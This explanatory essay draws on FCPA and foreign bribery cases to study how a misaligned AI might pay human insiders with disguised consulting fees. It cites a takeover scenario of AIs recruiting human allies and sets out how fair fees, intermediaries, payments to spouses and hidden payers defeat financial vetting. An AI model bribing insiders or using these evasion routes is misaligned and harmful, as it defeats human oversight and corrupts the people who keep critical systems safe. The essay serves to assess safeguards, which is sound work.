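# Bribes disguised as consulting fees: what foreign bribery cases show about an AI that pays insiders

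## The bribery law behind the cases, and the question they raise about AI

Foreign bribery means giving money or another benefit to an official of another country to win or keep business. Many companies paid such bribes through an intermediary, such as an agent, a consultancy or an offshore company. They recorded the cost as a fee for services, and the intermediary passed some of the money to the official. Prosecutions under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) have left a long public record of these payments. That record bears on the newer question of whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could pay people in critical posts in forms that look like ordinary income.

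If some critical tasks still require a person, such as entering a guarded site or giving an approval that the rules reserve for humans, then an AI with its own aims would need help from an insider, and payment is one way to get it. An insider is someone whose job gives them access to a system, site or decision that others want to influence.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human skills coordinate to overpower humanity, and asks how they could do it without bodies. Their first problem is that people can switch off the servers they run on. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could "recruit human allies" through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and acquire property, and because humans would officially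 own the property, the authorities could find it very hard to detect what was going on. AIs could earn money, for instance by trading in financial markets, and could reward allies with valuable intellectual property or instructions for making a lot of money. Karnofsky calls the scenario "necessarily speculative", and it is not evidence that an AI would try this or succeed. Its main example also involves several hundred million copies of an AI. The case of one paid insider is smaller and easier to study, because humans have been paying insiders for a long time.

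Financial monitoring is an attractive safeguard because a bribe, unlike persuasion or a threat, leaves traces in the recipient's finances, such as a deposit, a paid-off debt or a new house. Governments already check the finances of people cleared for access to secrets or critical sites, both at formal reviews and through automated record checks in between, a practice called continuous vetting. The same approach could cover anyone whose help a misaligned AI would need. Investigators might struggle to work out who or what was paying, but they could start with the insider, a known person with a bank account and a tax return. However, these checks mostly look for unexplained money, so they can miss a bribe disguised as a consulting fee.

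### The ban on bribes and the duty to keep accurate books

The FCPA grew out of the Watergate scandal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, discovered that more than 400 US companies had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in bribes to foreign officials. Companies had kept secret slush funds and falsified their records to hide the payments, according to *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, the official handbook from the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the SEC, which enforce the law. Congress responded with a law in two parts, one about the payments and one about the records.

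The first part bans bribes. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, a company may not corruptly offer, pay, promise or authorise anything of value to a foreign official to influence an official act or gain an improper advantage, where the aim is to obtain or retain business. "Corruptly" means that the payer intends to make the official misuse the post. The terms are broad, and there is no minimum amount. A foreign official can be any employee of a foreign government, of one of its agencies or "instrumentalities", or of a public international organisation. A federal appeals court held in 2004, in *United States v. Kay*, that bribes to reduce customs duties and sales taxes could count as bribes to obtain or retain business, since lower costs help a company against its competitors.

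The bribe also does not have to reach an official. DOJ and SEC describe a New York real estate broker who promised a middleman $2.5 million for an official at a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund and paid $500,000 of it up front. The middleman had no relationship with the official and kept the money, but the broker was still convicted under the FCPA.

The ban has an exception, relevant to a case below, for "facilitating" payments, which speed up routine actions such as processing a visa or connecting a telephone line. A decision to award business never counts as routine.

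The second part requires issuers, roughly the companies with securities trading on US markets, to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. It also forbids any person or business from knowingly falsifying those books. This gives the authorities a second way to pursue a disguised payment, because an issuer that records a bribe as a consulting fee has made a false entry, which is itself a violation.

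The ban on bribes covers more people and firms than the accounting rules do. It applies to issuers, to US citizens, residents and businesses, and to the officers, employees and agents who act for them. Since 1998 it has also applied to other foreign people and firms that do anything to further a bribe while on US territory. Many of the companies involved are therefore not American. At the end of 2015, 923 foreign companies were registered with the SEC. The lawyers Luskin and Vuona, in *Pattern or Paranoia* (2026), count foreign companies in nine of the ten largest FCPA settlements, including the German firm Siemens, which paid $800 million in 2008, and the French firm Airbus, which settled for $2.3 billion in 2020. The ban covers only bribes to foreign officials, so bribing a guard at an American power station or an engineer at a private laboratory falls under other laws.

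Congress banned indirect payments as well as direct ones. The statute covers payments to "any person, while knowing that all or a portion" of the money will go to an official, "directly or indirectly". Without that clause, a company could escape the law by hiring a consultant to pay the bribe. The central issue is therefore what the company knew about the consultant, and the legal meaning of "knowing" includes some people who deliberately avoided finding out.

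The DOJ and SEC list "consulting fees" and "commissions" among the guises for cash bribes, and give a hypothetical example. An energy company with shares on a US exchange wants to build a refinery abroad with a European partner. Executives of both firms meet in New York and decide to hire a supposed consultant, who will use part of his commission to bribe oil ministry officials. The officials receive millions of dollars, and the two firms win the contract. The FCPA covers all three parties: the energy company as an issuer, the consultant as its agent and as someone who helped plan the bribe in the United States, and the European partner because its executives attended the New York meeting.

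### The official who takes the bribe

The FCPA bans paying bribes but doesn't cover the foreign officials who take them. Congress made taking them a crime in December 2023 with the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act. The *Foreign Extortion Prevention Technical Corrections Act* (2024) replaced the first version seven months later, so some accounts call it a 2024 law. A foreign official now commits a US crime by corruptly demanding, seeking or accepting anything of value in return for influence over an official act in connection with business. The law applies if the official, or someone acting for the official, is in the United States at the time, or if the money comes from an issuer or a US person or business. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. The law covers benefits that an official takes "directly or indirectly" and benefits for "any other person", so an official can't avoid it by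 having the money go to a relative.

On November 16, 2026, DOJ announced the first case under the Act, against Ada Serrano, consul general of Honduras in Atlanta from July 2022 to March 2026. So far the case consists of allegations. According to the indictment, as WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) summarises it, Serrano took bribes from about July 2023 from a Tennessee company that arranged consulate appointments for its clients and drove them there. In exchange, the company could book appointments that the consulate would otherwise have refused, and its clients went ahead of other people. Each client paid a single price of about $300, which covered both the company's real services and the bribe.

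Prosecutors believe Serrano collected at least $375,000 in cash, according to *Former Honduran consulate leader indicted in Atlanta bribery case* (Manins, 2026). They charged her with violating the Act, conspiring to violate it and conspiring to launder money, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. Her two adult sons and a former consulate employee face conspiracy charges. According to the indictment, most of the cash went to two relatives, who deposited some of it in their personal bank accounts. Prosecutors also allege that Serrano used encrypted messaging apps to hide the scheme. They told the court that their evidence includes financial records, text messages, cooperating witnesses and many covert recordings of the defendants discussing the scheme. If that is right, much of the evidence beyond the financial records came from people close to the scheme.

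DOJ has not publicly charged the company that paid. WilmerHale suggests that charges may come later, that the company may have cooperated, or that DOJ may regard the money as facilitating payments, which the FCPA permits and the newer Act does not. The sums also look much smaller than those in a typical FCPA case.

### What kind of evidence the cases are

Court papers in these cases carry very different weight. An indictment gives the prosecutors' account before anyone has tested it. A guilty plea or a settlement contains admissions. A conviction at trial means a jury found the charges proved beyond reasonable doubt after the defence had a chance to contest them.

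Most cases against companies end in a settlement, often a deferred prosecution agreement, in which DOJ files a charge and agrees to drop it after a few years if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. The company accepts responsibility for an agreed statement of facts, which is often the fullest public account of how the scheme worked. TIGO Guatemala, a telephone company, signed such an agreement in 2025 over monthly cash payments to members of the Guatemalan Congress. The company had reported the matter itself in 2015, and DOJ reopened it in 2020 after receiving new evidence from other sources, according to a review of recent enforcement by the law firm Steptoe.

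DOJ can also decline to prosecute and still publish what it found. It did so in 2025 with the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had disclosed that employees of its Indian subsidiary paid about $1.47 million in bribes to officials at six state-owned banks. The employees used intermediaries and booked the payments as marketing expenses. Liberty Mutual gave up nearly $4.7 million.

An agreed statement of facts is good evidence of amounts and payment routes, but weaker evidence of what a particular executive knew. The company makes admissions against its own interest, usually with access to its ledgers and emails. But lawyers for both sides negotiate the wording, the company has a strong reason to accept a version that closes the matter, and individuals described in it have had no opportunity to respond. Claims about what executives knew can go untested for years. In 2019, DOJ charged two former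 executives of Cognizant, a technology company, over alleged bribes of about $2 million for building permits in India. It dropped the case in 2025, before any jury had decided it.

Companies almost never go to trial in FCPA cases, so courts have had few chances to interpret the law. The statute was 35 years old when the law firm Gibson Dunn (2012) noted the "limited body of judicial precedent." In October 2025, DOJ obtained an indictment of the voting-machine company Smartmatic over alleged bribes to an election official in the Philippines. It was the first FCPA indictment of a company in more than a decade, and Smartmatic is contesting the charges.

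Individuals, who face prison, fight charges more often, and recent juries have convicted several of them. In September 2025, a jury found Carl Zaglin, the head of a company in the US state of Georgia, guilty of bribing Honduran officials. The Justice Department (2025) credited authorities in Belize, Colombia and Spain with helping the investigation. In August 2026, another jury convicted Asante Berko, a former Goldman Sachs banker, over bribes to officials in Ghana for a power-plant contract. Berko challenged the verdict, but the judge upheld it. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the jury had heard recordings of Berko and witness testimony, and had seen bank records and his emails with colleagues and alleged accomplices.

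Guilty pleas fall somewhere in between. On October 21, 2026, Charles Finkel, a former executive of the security-printing company Sicpa, admitted conspiring to violate the FCPA in Brazil. Prosecutors say a consulting company Finkel owned made more than 70 payments, totaling over $14 million, to a company owned by the wife of a senior tax official. Finkel also consented to a money judgment of $14.85 million, according to MLex's *Former Sicpa executive to forfeit $14.8 million after plea*. Yet a Brazilian appeal court had overturned bribery-related convictions of Finkel, the official and the wife in 2022. The plea settles Finkel's guilt in the United States but does not bind the couple who allegedly received the money.

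The record includes only schemes that somebody discovered. The cases can show how those schemes failed, but not how many others went unnoticed, which is the number that would be most useful for the question about AI.

### Enforcement since 2025

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered DOJ to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days, with exceptions allowed, and to review existing ones. According to the order, "excessive, unpredictable" enforcement made American companies less competitive. The lawyers Luskin and Vuona checked a related claim by comparing similar US and foreign companies in about a decade of criminal cases, and found no sign that prosecutors had treated either group more harshly. Foreign companies did tend to settle on worse terms, but Luskin and Vuona attributed this to those companies being less willing to report themselves and cooperate.

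The pause ended in June 2025 with new guidelines. Prosecutors now give priority to serious misconduct rather than routine business practice, and to bribery that is linked to drug cartels or other criminal organisations, cost US companies business, or affects national security (in ports, defence or critical infrastructure, for example). DOJ's specialist unit still exists, reportedly with fewer staff. The SEC has closed several investigations, and its FCPA unit has had no publicly identified head since early 2025, according to Steptoe. Nephew (2026) judged in *A Year Later* that the pause, the staff cuts and reversals on sanctions had weakened US enforcement. The number of cases fell in 2025, but these changes make the fall a poor measure of whether companies were paying fewer bribes.

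Cases have continued through 2026. In March DOJ indicted a Houston oil consultant over an alleged plan to bribe an official at Pemex, Mexico's state oil company. During the year it also dropped its prosecution of the Indian industrialist Gautam Adani and others. In July an agricultural company agreed to pay $10 million and overhaul its compliance programme, as Appel (2026) reported in *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*. Some cases concern very old conduct. BizJet, an aircraft-maintenance firm in Oklahoma, settled with DOJ in March 2012 over bribes in Latin America. Its former sales manager Jald Jensen pleaded guilty in October 2026, five months after Interpol and Panama's border police found and arrested him.

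## When a consulting fee is a bribe

A bribe is something of value given or offered to a person to influence how they carry out a duty. Suppose a company pays an engineer at a data centre $20,000 to let an unauthorised visitor into the server hall. The payment is a bribe, even if the company calls it a consulting fee, because the engineer has a duty to keep such visitors out and the company is paying the engineer to break it.

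US law on federal officials has the same structure. Section 201 of the federal criminal code, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise "anything of value" to a public official in order to influence an official act, bring about a fraud on the United States, or induce the official to breach a lawful duty. A matching clause covers the official who demands or accepts the bribe. *Public Corruption*, a law-review survey, lists four elements of the offence: a thing of value, a present or selected public official, an official act to influence, and a corrupt intent or intent to influence. For insiders, the clause on breach of duty may matter more than the one on official acts. The statute defines an official act as a decision or action on a matter that may come before the official, so opening a door or copying a file might not qualify, though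 either could still breach a lawful duty.

A bribe doesn't have to succeed to be illegal. DOJ and SEC give the hypothetical case of an employee at a state electricity commission who offers a company its competitors' confidential bids in return for a holiday in Paris. The company pays for the holiday and receives the bids, but loses the contract. It has still violated the FCPA, even though the employee proposed the deal.

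A payment can be a bribe whatever the payer calls it, because the name is not an element of the offence. DOJ and SEC list more than a dozen headings under which companies have recorded bribes, including royalties, rebates, after-sales service fees and petty cash. A New Jersey telecommunications company spent millions of dollars on about 315 trips for Chinese officials, many of them mainly for sightseeing, and either left the cost out of its books or recorded it as "consulting fees".

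A payment can be a bribe even when it is accurately described. A pharmaceutical company donated to a small charity that restored castles and was headed by a foreign official. The charity was genuine, but internal documents showed that the company's subsidiary regarded the donations as "dues" it had to pay for the official's help. However, DOJ and SEC point out that deliberately misdescribing an expense may indicate corrupt intent.

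### Rewards without a prior agreement

Bribery requires an actual or intended exchange. The Department of Justice's *Particular Elements*, a page from its manual for prosecutors, compares it to a contract, with one thing given for another. Section 201 also contains a lesser offence, the illegal gratuity, which is a payment "for or because of" an official act and doesn't require a bargain. A federal official can go to prison for up to 15 years for taking a bribe and up to two years for taking an illegal gratuity.

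The difference decided a recent case about an alleged consulting fee. James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, in 2013, when the city agreed to buy five rubbish trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer wrote Snyder a cheque for $13,000. Snyder said the money was for consulting work, while prosecutors said it was a reward for the contracts. They charged him under section 666, which covers most state and local officials. According to Ballotpedia's *Snyder v. United States*, a jury convicted him in 2021 at a second trial, after the judge had set aside an earlier conviction on the same charge.

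In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court reversed Snyder's conviction by six votes to three. The majority held that section 666 covers bribes but not gratuities. Under that reading, an official who agrees to a reward before acting has taken a bribe, even if the money comes later. Section 666 does not cover an official who first hears of a reward after acting, although other laws may. The dissenting justices thought this misread the statute, which covers officials who corruptly accept payments "intending to be influenced or rewarded". The Court did not have to decide whether Snyder had done any consulting.

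When a bribe is disguised as a consulting fee, the date of the agreement can matter more than the date of the payment. Bank records show when the money moved, but the agreement may have been made only in conversation.

### Three kinds of consulting fee

A payer can bribe an insider with a consulting fee by paying for work nobody does, by overpaying for real work, or by paying a fair price for real work in order to win the insider's favour.

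An American electronics company admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement to paying consultants who, in the words of DOJ and SEC, "did little or no actual consulting work". The money came from a budget that one senior executive controlled, and the company recorded it in its ledger as "consultant payments".

The usual way to detect a no-work fee or an inflated one is to compare the fee with the market value of the work. DOJ and SEC suggest that companies confirm that an outside consultant is really doing the work and that the pay is commensurate with it. The calculation is simple:

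amount left to explain = fee − (hours worked × market rate per hour)

Suppose the data-centre engineer spends ten hours advising a company on cooling systems, and engineers with similar experience charge $300 an hour. The work is worth $3,000. If the company pays $20,000, the extra $17,000 needs an explanation.

| Kind of fee | Hours worked | Market value | Fee paid | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
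| No work | 0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Inflated | 10 | $3,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| Fair | 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |

The $17,000 is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove a bribe. The company may have needed an answer overnight, paid for the right to call on the engineer all year, or simply negotiated badly. The market rate is also uncertain. If comparable engineers charge between $200 and $600 an hour, $14,000 to $18,000 of the $20,000 fee is unexplained, which is still a reason to ask questions. But if the fee were $4,500, the company could have overpaid by as much as $2,500 or underpaid by as much as $1,500, so the comparison would be of little use. The comparison also assumes that the engineer worked ten hours, and an invoice is weak evidence of that because it comes from the people whose dealings are in question.

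When the fee is fair, comparing it with the market value of the work does not reveal the engineer's gain. A company that pays $3,000 for ten hours of work worth $3,000 has not overpaid, but the engineer still benefits from getting the work. If the engineer could otherwise have earned $100 an hour, the job is worth $2,000 more than the alternative. At $300 an hour, 300 hours a year would bring in $90,000. The fee would still equal the market value, but an engineer with that much income from one client might be reluctant to refuse it a favour.

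The market-value test can show whether the payer got its money's worth, but not why it chose this engineer over another. Most experts who earn fair fees outside their main job are presumably doing nothing wrong, and their accounts would look the same as those of an engineer whose client was buying goodwill.

### Evidence of purpose

When the fee is fair, the evidence has to come from the circumstances of the payment, such as its timing. The Department of Justice manual cites a 1982 appeals court decision for the rule that prosecutors can prove an exchange through a pattern of payments and official acts. A single payment doesn't establish a pattern, but if the engineer's consulting work arrives shortly before each decision the client cares about and stops when the engineer moves to another post, coincidence is a poor explanation.

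The choice of person can also suggest that a fee is a bribe. One test is whether the payer would have hired the same person on the same terms if that person had held a different job. The Hong Kong subsidiary of a Swiss bank would have had trouble passing this test, because it systematically hired and promoted the children of Chinese officials to win business from their parents. The bank paid a $47 million criminal fine and gave up about $30 million.

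A consulting contract may tie payment to a decision instead of to the work. In a hypothetical from DOJ and SEC, a company bidding for a $50 million government contract hires a local businessman with strong political ties. He will receive a monthly retainer and 3% of the value of any contract the company wins, which would be $1.5 million here. The agencies treat the success fee and the vague description of his services as two of several reasons to investigate him before signing. Success fees are common in honest sales work, so this one is only a warning sign, but unlike an hourly fee, it shows that the payer values the outcome.

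The best evidence is often what people wrote or said at the time, such as the subsidiary's description of its donations as "dues". Bank statements rarely contain such words. According to DOJ and SEC, an executive who tells others to pay "whoever you need to" in a foreign government to get a contract has violated the FCPA.

Some circumstances suggest that a payment is not a bribe. Companies can ask DOJ in advance whether a planned arrangement would lead to enforcement under the FCPA, and its published answers show which facts reassure it. In 2010 it cleared a US company to employ a foreign official at a facility the company was building abroad for a US government agency. According to Crowell's *DOJ Allows Hiring of Foreign Official under the FCPA* (2010), the agency had directed the hiring at the foreign country's request. The work was separate from the official's government job, and the official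 had no role in matters affecting the company.

In 2014 DOJ likewise saw no need to act against a US company that planned to buy out a foreign official's shares in a business. The official's agency was a financial services client, but the official agreed to stay out of any decision about giving business to the companies involved. Subject to Inquiry's *Not Every Payment to a Foreign Official Is a Bribe* (2014) lists signs of corrupt intent as the first of four factors DOJ considered.

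This kind of recusal is a strong safeguard when everyone knows who the payer is and what it wants. An official who has no say over a company's contracts has little to offer it in return for a bribe. But recusal would be a much weaker safeguard against a payer whose identity or aims were hidden, because nobody would know which decisions the insider should stay out of.

### An expert's access, a spouse's fee and an unknown payer

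An expert may sell both knowledge and access. For example, a specialist in power grids may also work for the ministry that approves grid connections. A company may lawfully pay for the specialist's knowledge but not for help with an approval. DOJ and SEC say it is not inherently illegal to hire a consultant with close political connections, or even an official, for legitimate services on a transaction unrelated to the official's job, though they recommend close scrutiny. They would want the official to confirm having no role in awarding the contract, to tell the government bodies concerned, and to certify that local law permits the work.

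It is hard to tell how much of the fee pays for knowledge and how much for access. If similar specialists charge $300 an hour and this one receives $500, the extra $200 could be the price of access. But if the company would never have hired the specialist without the ministry post, it is paying the whole fee for access, even at $300. Section 201 requires an intent to influence but does not say that this must be the payer's only intent. Genuine expertise is therefore evidence for the defence, but it does not rule out bribery.

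In 2010, a company asked DOJ about hiring a consultant who was also an agent of a foreign government. Based on the limited facts it had, DOJ concluded that the consultant was not a foreign official. But it declined to give an opinion on the rest of the contract and warned that the relationship increased the risk of FCPA violations, according to a commentary on Mondaq (2010).

A fee paid to the insider's spouse can also be a bribe, even though the insider receives nothing directly. Suppose the company hires the engineer's husband, an accountant, at a normal rate for real accounting work. Like the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, section 201 covers bribes that go to someone else, so a federal official can commit bribery by arranging for her husband to get the work. The market-value test again gives zero, and whether the fee is a bribe depends on whether the company hired the husband to influence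 his wife.

What the wife knew also matters. If the company never mentioned the job to her and she did not connect it with her own work, she has agreed to nothing. The gratuity offence in the U.S. Code is narrower than the bribery offence. On the recipient's side, it covers only what the official accepts "personally", so it may not cover a thank-you payment made to a spouse without an earlier bargain.

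Finally, an insider who doesn't know who is paying can still be taking a bribe. Section 201 sets separate conditions for the giver and the recipient. The recipient must corruptly accept something in return for being influenced or for breaching a duty, but the wording does not require the recipient to know where the money came from. An official who sold access to a stranger would be taking a bribe whether the stranger worked for a rival company, a foreign state or a misaligned AI.

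An insider who honestly believes that the fee is only for consulting has not taken a bribe, though the payer may have offered one. This case is awkward for anyone monitoring the insider, who knows of nothing wrong and has no reason to hide the income. If the client later asks for a favour and hints that future work depends on it, the insider learns what the client wants. Agreeing to the favour in return for more work would then be taking a bribe, even though the insider accepted the earlier fees innocently.

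### Which law covers which insider

The same fee can break different laws, or possibly none, depending on who employs the insider. US federal employees face the strictest rules. Besides section 201, *18 USC 209* applies to employees of the executive branch and independent agencies. It prohibits them from receiving any salary, or any addition to their salary, from a source other than the government as compensation for their government service. The ban covers both the employee and the person or company that pays.

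The ban in section 209 applies even without proof of a bargain or a corrupt purpose. If a company pays a federal inspector a monthly "consulting fee" for doing the inspector's ordinary job, the payment can be illegal even if the inspector treats the company like everyone else. But the ban mostly does not cover a fair fee for separate work, such as teaching mathematics in the evenings. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 209* (2004), it concerns employees' pay for "doing their official Government duties". If a company pays for the mathematics lessons to win the inspector's favour, prosecutors would have to prove that purpose under section 201.

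Many workers whom a government has cleared for access to secrets or critical sites are employed by contractors. Section 209 covers government officers and employees. Section 201 also covers a "person acting for or on behalf of the United States" in an official function, so it can apply to some contractors' staff. Whether it covers a particular guard or technician would depend on the job.

Section 666, the law in the Snyder case, also applies outside government. It covers agents of any organisation that receives more than $10,000 a year in federal assistance, where the business at stake is worth at least $5,000. This could include a laboratory with a large federal grant or a private AI company that receives such assistance. The maximum sentence is ten years.

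An employee of a seemingly private company can be a foreign official under the FCPA if a foreign government owns enough of the company. In a case about a Haitian telephone company, a federal appeals court held that the law covers staff of an entity that a foreign government controls and that performs a function the government treats as its own. Control usually requires a majority stake, but DOJ and SEC cite an exception involving bribes to employees of a Malaysian telecommunications company. The finance ministry held only 43% of that company, but it could veto major spending, and most senior officers were political appointees. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a state-controlled data centre could be a foreign official.

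Commercial bribery law covers the staff of ordinary private firms, including most data centres and AI laboratories. Commercial bribery usually means paying an employee, without the employer's consent, to influence how the employee does the job. The rules vary by state and country. The United States has no general federal ban on it, although Congress has banned it for employees of financial institutions.

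Federal prosecutors can sometimes prosecute commercial bribery under the Travel Act. This law makes it a crime to travel across state or national borders, or to use the mail or other interstate facilities, with intent to promote certain unlawful activities, including violations of state commercial bribery laws. Prosecutors therefore cannot bring such a charge without a suitable state statute. In 2009 a California company that had bribed both foreign officials and private employees pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the FCPA and the Travel Act.

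Prosecutors can also use fraud law. In 2006 a foreign subsidiary of a US-listed company pleaded guilty to FCPA and wire fraud charges. It had overcharged its customers and used some of the money for kickbacks to their employees. Managers at state-owned and private steel producers in China and South Korea received almost $2 million, which the subsidiary disguised as refunds, commissions and other ordinary expenses. Only the managers at the state-owned producers could count as foreign officials, so prosecutors needed more than the FCPA to cover the whole scheme.

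## What the intermediary does

An intermediary gives the payer contacts, a commercial reason for the payment, and distance from the official. A company that is new to a country may not know which official controls a contract or whether that official takes bribes, and an offer to the wrong person could end in an arrest. A local agent may already know. Sargeant Marine, an asphalt supplier, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to violate the FCPA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted bribing an official at Ecuador's state oil company to win a 2014 contract. It used an agent with close ties to a decision-maker there.

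The agent also gave Sargeant Marine a seemingly legitimate reason to pay. A company cannot innocently explain a transfer to an official at its customer, but companies routinely pay agents' commissions. Sargeant Marine paid the commissions under a sham contract, one for services that the parties do not expect anyone to perform, or do not expect to be worth the stated amount.

The intermediary separates the company from the official by splitting the payment in two. The company's bank statement shows a commission to an agent, and the official's shows money from the agent. Someone with only one statement cannot see both ends of the bribe and needs the intermediary's records or testimony to connect them. So checks on an insider's finances may find a client without revealing who paid the client. Some payers lengthen the chain with companies whose papers hide the real owner.

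### How common intermediaries are, and how large the bribes

The best-known counts come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries whose convention against foreign bribery took effect in 1999. The OECD (2014) studied 427 cases that 17 countries had concluded by June 2014. It reported that three out of four involved intermediaries, though its detailed figures show 304 cases, or 71%. Another 14% had no intermediary, and the OECD could not tell in the remaining 15%. Among the cases where it could tell, about 84% involved intermediaries.

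Agents, such as sales representatives, distributors and brokers, acted as intermediaries in 41% of the 304 cases. Companies, including local consulting firms and companies that belonged to the official, did so in 35%, lawyers in 6% and the official's relatives in 3%.

The OECD counted every punished person or company as a separate case, so a scheme with eight defendants counts as eight cases. If schemes with many defendants are more likely to involve intermediaries, which seems plausible, the study overstates the share of schemes that used them.

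A later study, the OECD's *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020), found an intermediary in 93 of 115 cases, or 81%. It covers only cases against companies, from January 2014 to June 2018. The two results are close, but both samples include only schemes that the authorities discovered and punished. Undiscovered schemes might use intermediaries more often, if intermediaries help hide the bribes, or less often, if involving another person makes discovery more likely.

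In the 2014 study, the average bribe was 10.9% of the value of the transaction, or $10.9 million on a $100 million contract. The average covers only the 55 cases for which the OECD knew both the size of the bribe and the value of the transaction, and a few very large bribes raise it. In two cases the bribe was more than half the value of the transaction. In 29 of the 55 it was less than 5%, so the typical bribe on a $100 million contract might be under $5 million.

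Bribes also tended to be a smaller share of bigger deals. Transactions with bribes under 5% averaged $834 million, while the average in each higher bracket was below $90 million. The 10.9% figure is therefore a particularly poor guide to billion-dollar contracts.

The OECD did not measure the agents' own fees, which add to the cost:

payment to the intermediary = bribe ÷ (1 − share the intermediary keeps)

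To get $10.9 million to the official, a company has to pay about $13.6 million if the agent keeps a fifth of the money, and $21.8 million if the agent keeps half. These shares are illustrations, since nobody has published a reliable average.

### What the payer gives up

Court records show that agents keep part of the money. In Brazil, Sargeant Marine used Bruno and Jorge Luz as agents, and their shell companies (companies with little or no real business) billed it for millions of dollars in commissions. The Luzes kept some of the commissions and distributed the rest to Brazilian officials, who included a member of Congress, a minister and two officials at the state oil company Petrobras. Both men pleaded guilty to the charges, which the law firm Willkie (2020) summarises.

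The payer has little control over how the agent splits the money with the official. It cannot sue an agent for failing to deliver a bribe, and it may never learn whether the official received anything. The middleman in the New York real estate case kept the entire $500,000.

Using an intermediary also adds at least one person who can testify, and often several, because people have to prepare the contracts, invoices and accounts for a false consulting arrangement. The OECD's 2020 study describes an in-house lawyer at a Singapore-based company who drew up false agreements with an agent, knowing that part of the money would go to Brazilian officials. A US court found the lawyer guilty in 2017, and the company and its US subsidiary agreed to pay more than $422 million. Accountants or auditors played some part in 40 of the study's 115 cases, most often by making the books look lawful.

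Prosecutors can offer an intermediary a lighter sentence in return for evidence. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a former Petrobras trader who pleaded guilty in 2019 helped prosecutors build a case against two people in the oil trade over bribes disguised as consulting fees and commissions. The trader had worked on the receiving side, but an intermediary can often describe both sides.

A misaligned AI would face the same trade-off. If it hired a human intermediary, it would gain that person's contacts but also create a witness whom investigators could question. If it did the intermediary's work itself, it would avoid creating that witness, but it would have to find the insider and supply a believable reason for the payment.

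### The Finkel case

Charles Finkel, the former Sicpa executive who pleaded guilty in October 2026, owned the consulting firm that allegedly passed on the bribes. Sicpa is a Swiss company that makes banknote ink. In 2008 Brazil's state-owned mint gave Sicpa's Brazilian subsidiary a five-year contract worth about $1.4 billion for a system that tracked drinks so the government could collect tax on them.

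The mint awarded the contract without competitive bidding. According to MLex's *Swiss authentication company Sicpa faces corruption probe in Brazil*, Brazilian prosecutors alleged that bribes led the authorities to treat the subsidiary as the only company able to do the work, which removed the need for a public tender.

US prosecutors say that a senior official in Brazil's federal tax service helped the subsidiary win and keep the business. The mint extended the arrangement until 2016, again without competition. Morrison Foerster also reports an allegation that, in a separate tender in 2014–15, the official gave the subsidiary confidential information about a rival bidder and helped manipulate the technical testing requirements in the subsidiary's favour.

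According to US prosecutors, Finkel's US-based firm sent the money in more than 70 payments to the firm owned by the official's wife. Brazilian prosecutors put the total at $14.5 million between January 2010 and June 2015 and described the services as fictitious. They also said that the official and his wife owned the receiving firm together, whereas US prosecutors described it as the wife's.

If both sets of prosecutors are describing the same payments, the wife's firm received around $200,000 about once a month for five and a half years. On paper, that could pass for a retainer from a regular client. The client was a consulting firm, not Sicpa, so a list of the wife's clients would not have revealed the connection to her husband's work. To find it, someone would have had to learn who owned the client and where its money came from. The payments totaled about 1% of the value of the original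 contract, well below the OECD average.

The case began in Brazil, where prosecutors identified both consulting firms. A court convicted Finkel, the official and the wife in May 2019. In October 2022, four months after the successful appeal, US prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against Finkel under seal.

Finkel pleaded guilty to a single count of conspiracy, but many of the details above still come only from prosecutors' documents. MLex reports that he agreed to pay $5 million by the end of October or by sentencing, whichever came first. Sentencing is due in February 2027. Sicpa was convicted in Switzerland over the same affair and still disputes the basis for the conviction. Pilet (2026), in *L'homme de SICPA au Brésil passe aux aveux devant la justice américaine*, argues that Finkel's confession weakens the company's defence.

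### Consultants in Nigeria and customs brokers in Mexico

The four engineering firms in the Bonny Island case hired outside agents. Between 1995 and 2004, the firms' joint venture won contracts worth more than $6 billion to build plants for liquefying natural gas on Bonny Island in Nigeria. One of the four, the American firm Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), pleaded guilty in 2009.

KBR admitted that the joint venture had hired two agents to pay bribes. A company controlled by Jeffrey Tesler, a London lawyer, was to bribe senior officials, and a Japanese trading company was to bribe more junior ones. The joint venture paid Tesler's company about $132 million and the trading company more than $50 million, under consulting contracts.

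KBR admitted that its chief executive and others had met senior Nigerian officials and asked them to name a representative with whom to negotiate the bribes. The executives therefore did not need Tesler for access to the top of the government. His main contribution may have been a contract that gave the joint venture a reason to send the money.

A French criminal investigation uncovered the payments. Tesler pleaded guilty in 2011, and a US court ordered him to forfeit $149 million. The OECD's 2014 study lists this as the largest financial penalty on an individual in a foreign bribery case. The order does not show how much of the money Tesler had passed on. KBR's former chief executive also pleaded guilty and went to prison.

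The bribes in the Scoular case were far smaller. The Scoular Company, the Nebraska agricultural firm that settled with the U.S. Department of Justice (DOJ) in July 2026, sent corn and other products to Mexico by train. Mexican officials inspected the trains for soil and other impurities, and failed inspections caused delays and extra costs. According to DOJ's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, customs brokers bribed officials between 2013 and 2019 to let contaminated trains through. The brokers paid about $2,000 a train and billed Scoular for "reinspection fees".

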